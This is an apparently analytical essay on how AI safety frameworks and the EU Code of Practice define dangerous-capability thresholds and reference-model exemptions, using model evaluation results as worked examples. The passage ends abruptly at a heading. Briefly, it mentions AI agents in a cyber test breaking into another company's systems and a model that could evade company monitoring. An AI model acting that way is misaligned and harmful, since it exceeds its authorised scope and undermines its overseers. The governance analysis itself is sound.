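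Google recommends a security level for each critical threshold, using a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. It recommends "level 2+" for weapons, cyber and manipulation, which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for fully automated research. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical threshold, Google must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, with the help of a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough).

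Anthropic asks mainly for a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, and lists measures that such an argument would probably need. For novel weapons, it expects the industry to need security at roughly RAND's level 4, well above Google's level 2+ for weapons. The levels differ mostly because the companies have different attackers in mind. Google reasons that the groups who would gain most from a model that reaches its weapons threshold are unlikely to be able to steal a well-guarded one. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

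### "Or" across domains, one level within each

Under all three policies, a model needs to reach the cut-off in only one domain to trigger safeguards. With the earlier cut-offs of 75 for hacking and 60 for biology, the company can assign safeguards without comparing models A and B. Model A, at (80, 40), gets the cyber safeguards, model B, at (50, 65), gets the biology safeguards, and model C, at (85, 70), gets both.

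Some safeguards cannot be set separately for each domain. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets all its abilities, so security has to meet the strictest requirement from any domain. Google recommends security level 4 for a model that crosses both the cyber and fully automated research thresholds. This does rank models, but by how much protection they need, which is easier to defend than ranking them by overall capability.

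A model can reach different levels of capability in different risk domains, which a single grade could not show. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

Within each domain, however, OpenAI still has to rate a model as below High, High, or Critical, so it has to combine everything that counts as biology into one rating. It used four tests of laboratory skill to decide whether Astra was High. Astra refused many of the questions. Because a model may refuse questions it could answer, OpenAI also calculated scores that counted refusals as correct answers.

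| Test | Score (%) | Score with refusals counted as correct (%) | Cut-off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

Astra passed three of the four tests with the adjustment and two without it. It would count as High under a rule requiring a pass on any one test, but not under a rule requiring all four. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but said laboratory studies might change that conclusion. This seems sensible, but it means that even a clear rule that crossing the threshold in any one domain is enough depends on a judgement about conflicting scores within a domain.

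Outside testing found the same unevenness, even within a single domain. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, and Sol reached 69%. On another of SecureBio's tests, Astra scored 61.6% and Sol 67.6%.

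Another problem with OpenAI's levels is that a model could be Critical in biology without being High, which makes little sense if the two are steps on one scale. The tests for High measure laboratory troubleshooting, while the tests for Critical measure prediction and design, such as working out how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra missed the cut-off on all four current Critical tests, but a specialised model could do well at design and badly at troubleshooting. Anthropic lists help with known weapons and help with novel ones as separate thresholds, so a model can cross either without the other.

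### Cyber as a test

A single measure of cyber ability can obscure differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved at finding software flaws but stayed well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The difference matters because defenders need to find flaws to fix them, while attackers need a working exploit. If a company summed up cyber ability in one number, better flaw-finding would move Opus 5 towards the threshold even if its ability to attack had barely changed.

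OpenAI's wording avoids part of this problem. One of its two conditions for High requires a model to automate both finding and exploiting flaws, so progress in finding them is not enough to meet that condition. Safeguards suited to a model like Opus 5 would be lighter on requests to find flaws than on requests to exploit them. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it can't be used to decide where to draw the line between the two.

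Epoch AI's separate index for cyber skills suits this purpose better than its general index, but it still merges different cyber benchmarks into one number. A model that is good at finding flaws and one that is good at exploiting them could therefore get the same score.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is a harder test because it is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the threshold, which requires only one of the two conditions in the table.

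OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They supervised it without giving it ideas. The system card reports that Astra found unknown flaws in both and produced working exploits, taking less than 12 hours for the operating system and 29 hours for the browser. The experts then realised that the browser version lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

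Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In a separate set of tests, Astra's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and in simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion.

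The first Critical condition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many", and Irregular's results leave some doubt about "hardened". The second condition concerns novel attacks on hardened targets and does not require many of them. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal but no advice on how to reach it, and it produced working exploits against both targets. In Irregular's tests of longer attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, although its average success rate was 59%.

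The evidence for either condition is strong but incomplete. OpenAI's own tests took place in a laboratory, and Astra had the targets' source code. However, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more ability. Rating Astra as Critical seems reasonable, but it was a judgement about mixed results, like the High rating in biology.

The rating had less drastic consequences than the framework's word "halt" suggests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it paused much of its work on Astra until it met new security requirements, but continued some training and testing under stricter controls. The slowdown was also a response to an incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and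 released Astra on 3 September.

Some of the safeguards applied only to cyber. OpenAI first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders. Others covered the whole model. OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools, whatever the task.

### Shaping a profile on purpose

Domain thresholds also give developers a reason to hold back one ability while improving others. For example, a developer might remove cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse, lowering the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

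A general score would barely reflect the change. On an index that averaged 40 tests equally, a loss of 10 points on one test would lower the total by 0.25 points. A cyber threshold at 85% on that hacking test would put the filtered model below the line and the unfiltered one above it. Domain thresholds are useful in this respect because some developers will remove a dangerous ability if doing so lets them avoid costly safeguards.

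But the filtered model could still be much better at hacking than its predecessor. If the previous model had scored 30% on the same test, the new one would have gained 60 points without the filter and 50 with it. General skill at programming and reasoning might account for much of that gain, which would make it hard to keep cyber ability from rising as other abilities improve.

Publishing the model's weights would weaken the filter further, because anyone with enough computing power could then train the model on the kind of material the developer had left out. For a model with public weights, the relevant profile is the one it could have after such training, and the developer's tests may understate it.

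### Where the splitting should stop

Defenders of domain thresholds can reply that if one level hides an important difference, the company should split the domain. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it separated its "Model Autonomy" domain into self-improvement, a model's ability to act alone over long periods, and its ability to survive and copy itself. OpenAI tracked only self-improvement, because it posed a distinct risk and needed different tests.

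In March 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. It said at the time that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". By July 2026 it again had a single threshold for automated research, which a model can meet in either of two ways.

A company that never divides risks into separate domains is left with one general score. If it keeps dividing them until every task has its own threshold, almost any strong model will cross at least one, and crossing one will be weak evidence of danger. Each new threshold also needs an account of how the ability leads to harm, a good test and a defensible cut-off, all of which are hard to develop. For three of its new biology tests, OpenAI acknowledged that setting a threshold was difficult and relied partly on a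 survey of 14 outside experts.

A reasonable rule is to split a domain for as long as two models at the same level in it could need different safeguards. Beyond that point, splitting adds work without changing any decision. In cyber, the difference between finding and exploiting flaws affects which requests a model should refuse, so it justifies separate thresholds for refusals. The difference matters less for protecting the weights, where one cyber threshold may be enough. In biology, known and novel weapons call for defences against different people, which supports Anthropic's two thresholds.

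By the same rule, OpenAI's combined domain for biology and chemistry looks too broad. OpenAI uses biological tests to set the level for both, because biological threats can be more severe. A model that is strong in chemistry but weak in biology could therefore reach a dangerous level in chemistry without the tests detecting it. OpenAI could keep one label for the two fields, but it would need to test chemistry separately.

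Separate thresholds do not help with abilities that matter in every domain. Google lists tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding among the "cross-cutting capabilities" that its assessments must cover. Cyber ability can also affect other domains. OpenAI warns that a model able to act alone for long periods and evade the company's monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Separate thresholds capture this danger poorly because it comes from abilities working together.

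Separate thresholds also don't help with a harm that nobody has listed. Google keeps looking for new risk domains and can add a threshold when it finds one. Until then, it considers the risk acceptable for any model that reaches none of its existing thresholds. A general capability score could at least prompt a closer look at such a model.

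## The case for comparison with a reference model

Supporters argue that if a new model is no better than an already assessed reference model on any relevant test, the earlier assessment can cover the new model too. A company that has spent months assessing one model would then not have to repeat the work for a cheaper and weaker one.

If a new model must be no better than a reference model at either hacking or biology, evaluators don't have to weigh one against the other. They also don't have to decide what score marks the start of serious danger, only whether the new model scores higher than the reference model. A virology quiz may be a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but it can still show which of two models knows more virology.

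The argument follows from the upward-closed condition. If gaining ability never takes a model out of the dangerous set, then losing ability never puts one in. So if the invented model C, which scores 85 on hacking and 70 on biology, is safe enough, then A (80, 40) and B (50, 65) should be too, even though A and B can't be ranked against each other. But if the company has assessed only A, that assessment can't cover B, which is better at biology.

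The inference also holds only if everything else stays the same. A model weaker than the reference model can still be more dangerous if it refuses fewer harmful requests, or if the company publishes its weights after keeping the reference model's weights secret.

### The rule in the EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed version of this rule is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the Code as a voluntary framework that companies can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks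 and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 2 reduces the work for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for any others on which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
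- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

An older model can serve as the reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. Years of use without serious harm are some evidence of safety, though weaker than an assessment. Companies will mostly have to use their own models as references, since their competitors rarely share weights.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

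1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, lightweight, up-to-date benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other reason to expect one.

The score condition requires the reference model either to dominate the new model or to tie with it on every benchmark. The new model fails if it scores higher on even one benchmark, however low its other scores are. The other two conditions cover changes that benchmarks don't measure, such as weaker safeguards or the publication of weights.

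A company applies the rule to each risk separately, so only the benchmarks relevant to that risk count. This makes the status easier to get, but the rule can miss a danger that comes from combining skills. Suppose A and B are both safe reference models and a new model, D, scores (60, 60). D is worse than A at hacking and worse than B at biology. The company can use A as the reference for cyberattacks and B for biological weapons, so D meets the score condition for both risks, even though no assessed model was as good as D at both skills. The company has to notice any danger from the combination under one of the other conditions.

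For a model with this status, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question, or give outside evaluators free access after release. It also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the status to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its own status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

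The Code makes a looser comparison in its rules on security. A model is exempt from all of them if its capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because nobody gains much by stealing a model worse than a free one. But the Code does not define "inferior", and a model could be worse than the free one at programming but better at biology. A thief interested in biology would then have a reason to steal it, so the exemption makes sense only if "inferior" means no better at any dangerous skill.

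### Measurement error, small gains and chains

The Code softens the score condition in two ways. A score may be higher within "a negligible margin of error", and the company may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. But the company must allow for measurement error, and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no figures for any of these.

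An allowance for error makes it easier for a new model to pass, while a safety margin makes it harder. Suppose the new model and the reference model each answer about half the questions correctly on a 200-question test. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points if the errors are independent. If the company treats differences of that size as negligible, a new model that scores 4 points higher than the reference model passes. If the company wants to be 95% confident that the new model is no better, the new model has to score about 8 points lower. The stricter approach suits the purpose better, because the company is asking to skip work on the grounds that the new model is no more capable.

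If each new model is no better than the previous one on any test, the last is no better than the first. This no longer holds when minor gains are allowed, because they can add up. Suppose the reference model scores 50, a company treats gains of 2 points as minor, and its next five models score 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. Each model is close to the one before, but the last scores 10 points above the reference model, the only one that anyone has fully assessed.

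The Code seems to rule this out implicitly. A reference model released after the chapter's publication must have completed the full risk assessment. When a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for the models that relied on it, which implies that those models had not completed the full assessment. On this reading, the company must compare all five models with the original, and a 10-point gain would be hard to call minor. A company could still argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions counts as complete. The AI Office could settle the matter by requiring companies to compare each model with the last fully assessed one.

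### GPT-4o as the reference model

We can compare the score condition with a single cut-off using the table that Hobbhahn and colleagues compiled for the Joint Research Centre. Their example cut-off was GPT-4o's overall score, and 24 of the 33 models fell below it. Three of the closest of these still beat GPT-4o on at least one measure. The figures below show how far each of the three leads GPT-4o in percentage points, with a minus sign where it trails.

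| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −3.8 | −2.0 | +8.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | −10.3 | +0.5 | +4.5 | −2.4 |
| Nova Pro | −4.7 | 0 | +1.6 | −8.5 |

All three are below the line by overall score, but none meets the score condition if GPT-4o is the reference. Four more of the 24 models fail it. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro score higher than GPT-4o on the science questions in GPQA-diamond, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B score higher in mathematics, though Llama 3 8B leads by only 0.1 points and the Llama 2 figure is the suspect one. The other 17 models meet the condition.

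If all the weights are positive, any model with a higher total than GPT-4o must beat it on at least one benchmark, so it also fails the score condition. The comparison rule therefore covers every model above the cut-off, but it can also cover models below it. In this case it covers all eight models above the cut-off and seven below.

The allowances greatly affect how many models pass. If leads of up to 3 points over GPT-4o count as negligible, 20 of the 24 models pass. If a model must instead score at least 3 points below GPT-4o on every benchmark, as a safety margin, only 14 pass.

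The result also depends on which benchmarks are used. These four are general tests, whereas the Code calls for benchmarks relevant to a particular risk. If mathematics has no bearing on the risk, Mistral Large passes, because it trails GPT-4o on the other three benchmarks. GPT-4o mini still fails, but only by a negligible half a point in science, or about one question in 200. Leaving out a benchmark gives it a weight of zero, so the comparison rule still requires judgements about what matters. It makes them simpler, however, because a regulator has to decide only whether mathematics is relevant, not how many points of mathematics offset a point of biology.

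### What it means to match the most advanced models

The Code's rule requires a model to be no better than a reference model, whereas the AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64) requires it to match or exceed the leaders. A model can satisfy both. A model with exactly the same scores as an assessed leader has high-impact capabilities, so the extra duties apply, but it also meets the score condition for having some of those duties lightened.

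The definition is clear enough if one model dominates all the others. If several models are undominated, the definition could mean at least four things. Suppose A and B are the most advanced models, D is at (60, 60), and E, a specialist, is at (82, 10).

| Possible meaning of "match or exceed" | A (80, 40) | B (50, 65) | D (60, 60) | E (82, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the leaders' best score on every skill | No | No | No | No |
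| Is at least as good as one leader on every skill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reaches the leaders' best score on some skill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No leader dominates it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring the best score on every skill can't be right, because even A and B would fail. Counting every undominated model would include almost every model as more skills were tested, because dominance would become rare. Counting any model with the best score on at least one skill would include narrow specialists like E, which seem out of place in a law about general-purpose models.

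The remaining meaning, that a model must be at least as good as one of the leaders on every skill, seems closest to the wording. But it leaves out D, an all-rounder that might be as dangerous as either leader. An equal-weight index would score both D and A at 60. Hobbhahn and colleagues use an index. They recommend setting the cut-off between the least capable model in the "most advanced" group and the most capable model outside it, which requires a ranking. For models like D, a general score has an advantage over comparison, provided the regulator is willing to defend the weights.

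A relative definition also changes when a better model is released. If C is released at (85, 70), it dominates A and B and becomes the single most advanced model. A and B then no longer match the most advanced models, although they are as dangerous as before. The Code's reference models do not have this problem, because releasing a better model does not make an older model's risks acceptable.

### Anthropic's "significantly more capable" clause

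Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also uses comparison to decide when a new model needs its own risk analysis. The company publishes reports on all its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly released model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy does not define the phrase.

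Anthropic's clause and the Code treat incomparable models in opposite ways. Suppose a company has analysed model A and is about to release model B, which is better than A at some things and worse at others. If "more capable" means better across the board, B is not more capable than A, so under Anthropic's clause the company does not have to do a new analysis. But B is not below A either, so it gets no exemption under the Code. The Code's default of keeping the duty in place is safer, because B is better than A at something that the earlier assessment may not have covered.

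The clause has mattered little so far because Anthropic analyses each major model in a system card. Anthropic noted in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it may do so even when the policy doesn't require it. Another trigger in the policy is better worded. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those already analysed. Because this trigger compares risks, a lead in one dangerous skill can count even if the model is weaker elsewhere.

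The comparisons in Anthropic's system cards vary in strength. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research, which is a claim of dominance. It also wrote that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview. This could mean that Mythos Preview was at least as good at everything, or only that it was better overall. In the Pareto sense, a model advances the frontier if it beats the leader at even one skill.

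### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, a comparison of this kind affected how thoroughly Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, a leading model, for biological risk. As a precaution, the company already treated the model as able to help with known weapons. Anthropic still had to determine whether it crossed the threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to stand in for scarce human experts. The reference model was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged to be below that threshold.

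Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. It did not run expert red-teaming sessions, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, or uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model's help. Its general reasoning is that such costly work is unlikely to change the risk assessment for a model that is not at the frontier.

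The results did not put Opus 5 clearly behind:

| Evidence | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Slightly ahead (0.59 to 0.56) |
| Designing and predicting biological sequences | Level or slightly ahead |
| The same task, with earlier graded attempts to learn from and more time | Slightly behind on all measures but one |
| Predictions for a gene-therapy tool | Level or ahead in all five versions |
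| Anthropic's general capability index | Too close to separate (162.1 to 161.3) |
| Day-long protein-design project | Clearly behind |

The main additional evidence was the protein-design project. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours to plan and carry out the project on its own and produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, with different effort settings. One run delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up part of the goal, and the other delivered nothing. In both runs, the model got stuck in long rounds of checking its own work.

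Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons and less capable overall than Mythos 5 in that area.

There is a good case for this judgement. The threshold concerns the whole process of developing a weapon, which takes long, open-ended work whose results are hard to check. The project resembled that work more closely than virology questions do. Anthropic also pointed out that its automated tests are short and set up to bring out a model's best performance, so they may miss what limits it in practice. Mythos 5 did slightly better on the longer version of the sequence task, which fits this explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, also considered the model weaker on the most worrying biological and cyber tasks, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on them.

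But the ranking rests on only three runs of the project, one with Mythos 5 and two with an early version of Opus 5, whereas each model made eight attempts at the sequence task. The threshold is also about well-resourced teams with scientific training, and such a team could tell a model that got stuck while checking to stop and move on. Red-teaming and uplift trials would have helped to show whether people can get round the problem, but Anthropic had skipped them because it considered Opus 5 the weaker model.

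The reference model was also close to the threshold. Anthropic had called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If a reference model is far below a threshold, a successor can be slightly better at a few things without much danger, but Mythos 5 left less room for such improvements.

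The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Opus 5 was at least as good as Mythos 5 at short, well-defined biological tasks and probably worse at long, open-ended ones, so neither could be ranked above the other. Anthropic could have placed Opus 5 below the threshold because of its failures in long projects, without ranking it below Mythos 5. It was less justified in using the ranking to skip the trials. In AI research, where Opus 5 scored higher on three of six tasks and lower on the other three, Anthropic called the two models "comparable".

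Opus 5 would also have had trouble under the Code's rule. Its virology score was 3 points higher than Mythos 5's, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the lead was negligible or did not materially increase the risk. The rule allows a company to make either argument about a higher score, but not to offset that score with poor results in a long project.

The ranking also affected how Anthropic used the models. Opus 5 kept the same level of biological protections as Opus 4.8. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, when the safety filter on Claude Fable 5.1 blocks a biology request, the request can pass automatically to Opus 5 because it is considered less capable in biology. That makes sense if Opus 5 is worse at everything that matters in biology, but if each model is better at some tasks, some requests may go to the model that is better at answering them. This is not necessarily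 dangerous, since the filters on Opus 5 still apply, but the overall ranking does not show that it is safe.

Two months later, Anthropic handled a similar case more cautiously. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports that the model's biology results "differed only modestly" from those of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not rank Opus 5.5 as weaker, but concluded that it was below the threshold for novel weapons because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. The company gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. External evaluators also tested the model before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

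A reference model is better used to identify a shared weakness. Such a weakness can support the same verdict on two models even if neither dominates the other, provided it is what keeps both below the threshold. The verdict on the new model still can't be more certain than the verdict on the old one, and Anthropic held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

### Statistical methods for partial rankings

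Statisticians have developed methods that rank some pairs of models and leave the others unranked. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (2024), Jansen, Schollmeyer, Rodemann, Blocher and Augustin compared classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on several measures of quality at once. They treated the benchmark datasets as a sample from a larger population so that they could quantify the uncertainty in their results.

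Jansen and colleagues compare classifiers using generalised stochastic dominance (GSD). One classifier dominates another if its results are worth at least as much on average under every valuation consistent with what is known about the measures' scales. If a measure gives only grades such as "low" and "high", any valuation that puts "high" above "low" is allowed. If differences on the measure are meaningful, as with percentage accuracy, fewer valuations are allowed and more pairs of classifiers can be ranked. The GSD-front is the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates. Jansen and colleagues built a statistical test for whether a new classifier belongs to the front, and a way to check how much the answer depends on the datasets being representative.

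Stochastic dominance can rank two models that a test-by-test comparison cannot. Suppose one model scores 30 and 70 on two tasks, and another scores 80 and 40. Each wins one task, so neither dominates in the usual sense. But if the tasks are two samples of the same skill, only the distribution of scores matters. In ascending order, the second model's scores are 40 and 80, both higher than the first's 30 and 70, so the second model stochastically dominates the first.

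Stochastic dominance is useful for a pool of similar tasks, such as 200 virology questions, where it doesn't matter which questions a model gets right. Assessors should not pool tasks that are separate steps towards a weapon. The first model scores 70 on the second task and the other scores 40, and an attacker may need help with exactly that step. An assessor could use stochastic dominance within each skill and ordinary dominance between skills.

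Blocher, Schollmeyer, Nalenz and Jansen keep the datasets separate in *Comparing Machine Learning Algorithms by Union-Free Generic Depth* (2024). For each dataset, they record which algorithms beat which others on all the measures, and leave a pair unranked if neither does. They then calculate how typical each of these partial orders is of the whole collection. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), Rodemann and Blocher use the same idea to compare optimisers, algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, and to find the test problems on which their ranking is unusual.

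An unusual ranking can be the most important result in a safety assessment. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 ranked differently in the protein-design project than in most of the shorter tests. A method of this kind could flag such a disagreement instead of averaging it away, but it could not determine which test better reflects the danger. Three runs would also be too few for a reliable result.

A regulator using any of these methods for exemptions would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Failing to show that a new model belongs on the front does not prove that the reference model dominates it. For an exemption like the Code's, the company should have to produce evidence that the new model is no better on each relevant skill, within a margin fixed before testing. This takes more data than finding no significant difference, and false alarms become more likely as the number of tests grows.

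## The case for thresholds on combinations of capabilities

Many severe harms take several steps, and an attacker who fails at one of them fails altogether. A ransomware gang, for example, has to break into a company's network, gain higher privileges, find the valuable files, copy them and encrypt the originals. Supporters of combination thresholds therefore argue that a policy should name the sets of skills that together complete all the steps. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar idea, the outcome-based threshold. A company starts with the outcomes it considers intolerable, works out scenarios that could produce them, and tests whether a model could make one of those scenarios possible.

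The right rule depends on how the skills lead to the harm. A compensatory rule suits skills that can substitute for each other. For example, a model that programs well may not need to know much about a particular piece of software, because it can experiment until something works. A conjunctive rule suits steps that must all succeed. A disjunctive rule suits separate routes to the same harm, or attackers who already have everything they need except one skill. Real attacks usually combine all of these cases.

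### Three steps and two models

Suppose an attack has three steps, and a model's score on each step is its chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the three scores.

Suppose an attack requires three steps, each with an independent chance of success. An uneven model succeeds at the steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and an even model succeeds at each with a probability of 0.5. The uneven model has the higher average (0.63 to 0.50), but it completes the attack only 8.1% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), while the even model completes it 12.5% of the time. An equal-weight index would therefore rank the less dangerous model higher.

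Multiplication is still partly compensatory, because strength at one step can make up for weakness at another, but the exchange rate between steps depends on where the model is weak. For the uneven model, one point on the third step is worth nine points on the first, and no strength elsewhere can make up for a zero at any step. This exchange rate comes from the structure of the attack, whereas the one in the formula proposed to the Joint Research Centre came from how widely 33 models' scores happened to spread.

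A conjunctive rule with a cut-off of 0.5 at each step is simpler, and it also flags the even model but not the uneven one. However, it is too crude to flag a model scoring (1, 1, 0.4), which would complete the attack 40% of the time.

All of this assumes that the model works alone. Now suppose a person helps, and the attackers use whichever of the two is better at each step.

| Help from a person | Uneven model (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Even model (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
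|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| Always succeeds at step 3 | 81% | 25% |
| Always succeeds at step 1 | 9% | 25% |

The uneven model becomes the more dangerous one once the person working with it can do the third step a little over 15% of the time. A person who can do only the first step makes hardly any difference to the uneven model.

The two models cannot be ranked, and which of them is more dangerous depends on who uses it. A combination threshold therefore has to specify the attacker as well as the skills. Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons partly do this, since one concerns people with basic technical training and the other expert teams.

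Another model could also supply the missing step. The earlier rule requires at least 75 in hacking and at least 60 in biology. Model A, at (80, 40), and model B, at (50, 65), each fall short when tested alone, but an attacker with access to both has the equivalent of (80, 65), which meets both requirements.

### All the steps of any path

Most harms can be caused in more than one way. For example, attackers can get into a network by finding a software flaw and writing an exploit for it, or by tricking an employee with a phishing email. Either way, they then have to move through the network to reach the valuable machines. If the cut-off for each skill is 70, a model crosses the threshold by reaching it in finding flaws *and* writing exploits *and* moving through networks, *or* in phishing *and* moving through networks.

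| Invented model | Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Phishing | Moving through networks | Average | Completes a path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 60 | No |
| G | 20 | 20 | 75 | 75 | 47.5 | Yes |

Model F has the higher average but can't turn the flaws it finds into working attacks. Model G is poor at half the skills but good enough at the two that make up the phishing path.

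This rule gives an upward-closed set with two minimal profiles, (70, 70, 0, 70) and (0, 0, 70, 70). They are incomparable, but either is enough to meet the threshold. If analysts discover another path, they can add its profile to the list without changing the existing ones.

A path can also combine skills from different domains, which separate domain thresholds can't do. Suppose a regulator has set its threshold using models A and B as the minimal profiles, and the all-rounder D, at (60, 60), falls below it. If analysts then find an attack that needs scores of only 55 in both hacking and biology, they can add (55, 55) as a third minimal profile. This puts D above the threshold without changing how A and B are classified.

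The main drawback of these thresholds is the analysis they require. Ten skills make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, and assessors can't test every group for danger. They have to work backwards from particular harms to the skills needed to cause them, and they may overlook a path to harm that nobody has used yet.

### Counting skills, as economists count deprivations

Economists who measure poverty have a similar problem. One person may be healthy but unschooled and another schooled but ill, so neither is clearly poorer. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) proposes a solution with two kinds of cut-off. The first is set separately for each dimension, such as health or schooling, and determines whether a person is deprived in it. The second is the number of deprivations at which a person counts as poor.

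The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with ten indicators. The two health indicators and two education indicators each have a weight of one sixth, and the six living-standards indicators each have a weight of one eighteenth. A household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least one third. For example, a household that lacks electricity, clean cooking fuel and adequate sanitation reaches only one sixth. If a child in that household is also missing school, the total reaches one third and the household counts as poor.

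For AI, assessors would count abilities instead of deprivations. They would set a cut-off for each skill, and a model would meet the threshold if it reached at least *k* cut-offs. The rule is disjunctive if *k* is one and conjunctive if *k* is the total number of skills. In the three-step attack, with cut-offs of 0.5 and *k* = 2, the uneven model reaches two cut-offs and the even model reaches three, so both meet the threshold. The minimal profiles are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5).

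The choice of *k* can be read as an assumption about how many of the three skills attackers can supply themselves. Requiring all three assumes they can supply none, requiring two assumes they can supply any one, and requiring one assumes they can supply any two. This makes *k* easier to argue about than the weights in an index, because experts on terrorism or cybercrime know something about what attackers can already do.

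The method also avoids the dispute about equal units, because it counts only whether a model reaches the cut-off on each skill. However, it treats a near miss the same as a very low score. A model scoring (0.49, 0.49, 0.49) reaches no cut-off, although it would complete the attack 11.8% of the time, almost as often as the even model.

Counting every step equally works poorly when some steps are much harder to replace than others. If attackers can easily buy stolen passwords but can't hire anyone to write exploits, exploit-writing should count for more. Weights could reflect this, as they do in the poverty index, but assessors would have to defend them. A list of paths avoids weights but requires assessors to know more about how each attack works.

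### Meta's enabling capabilities

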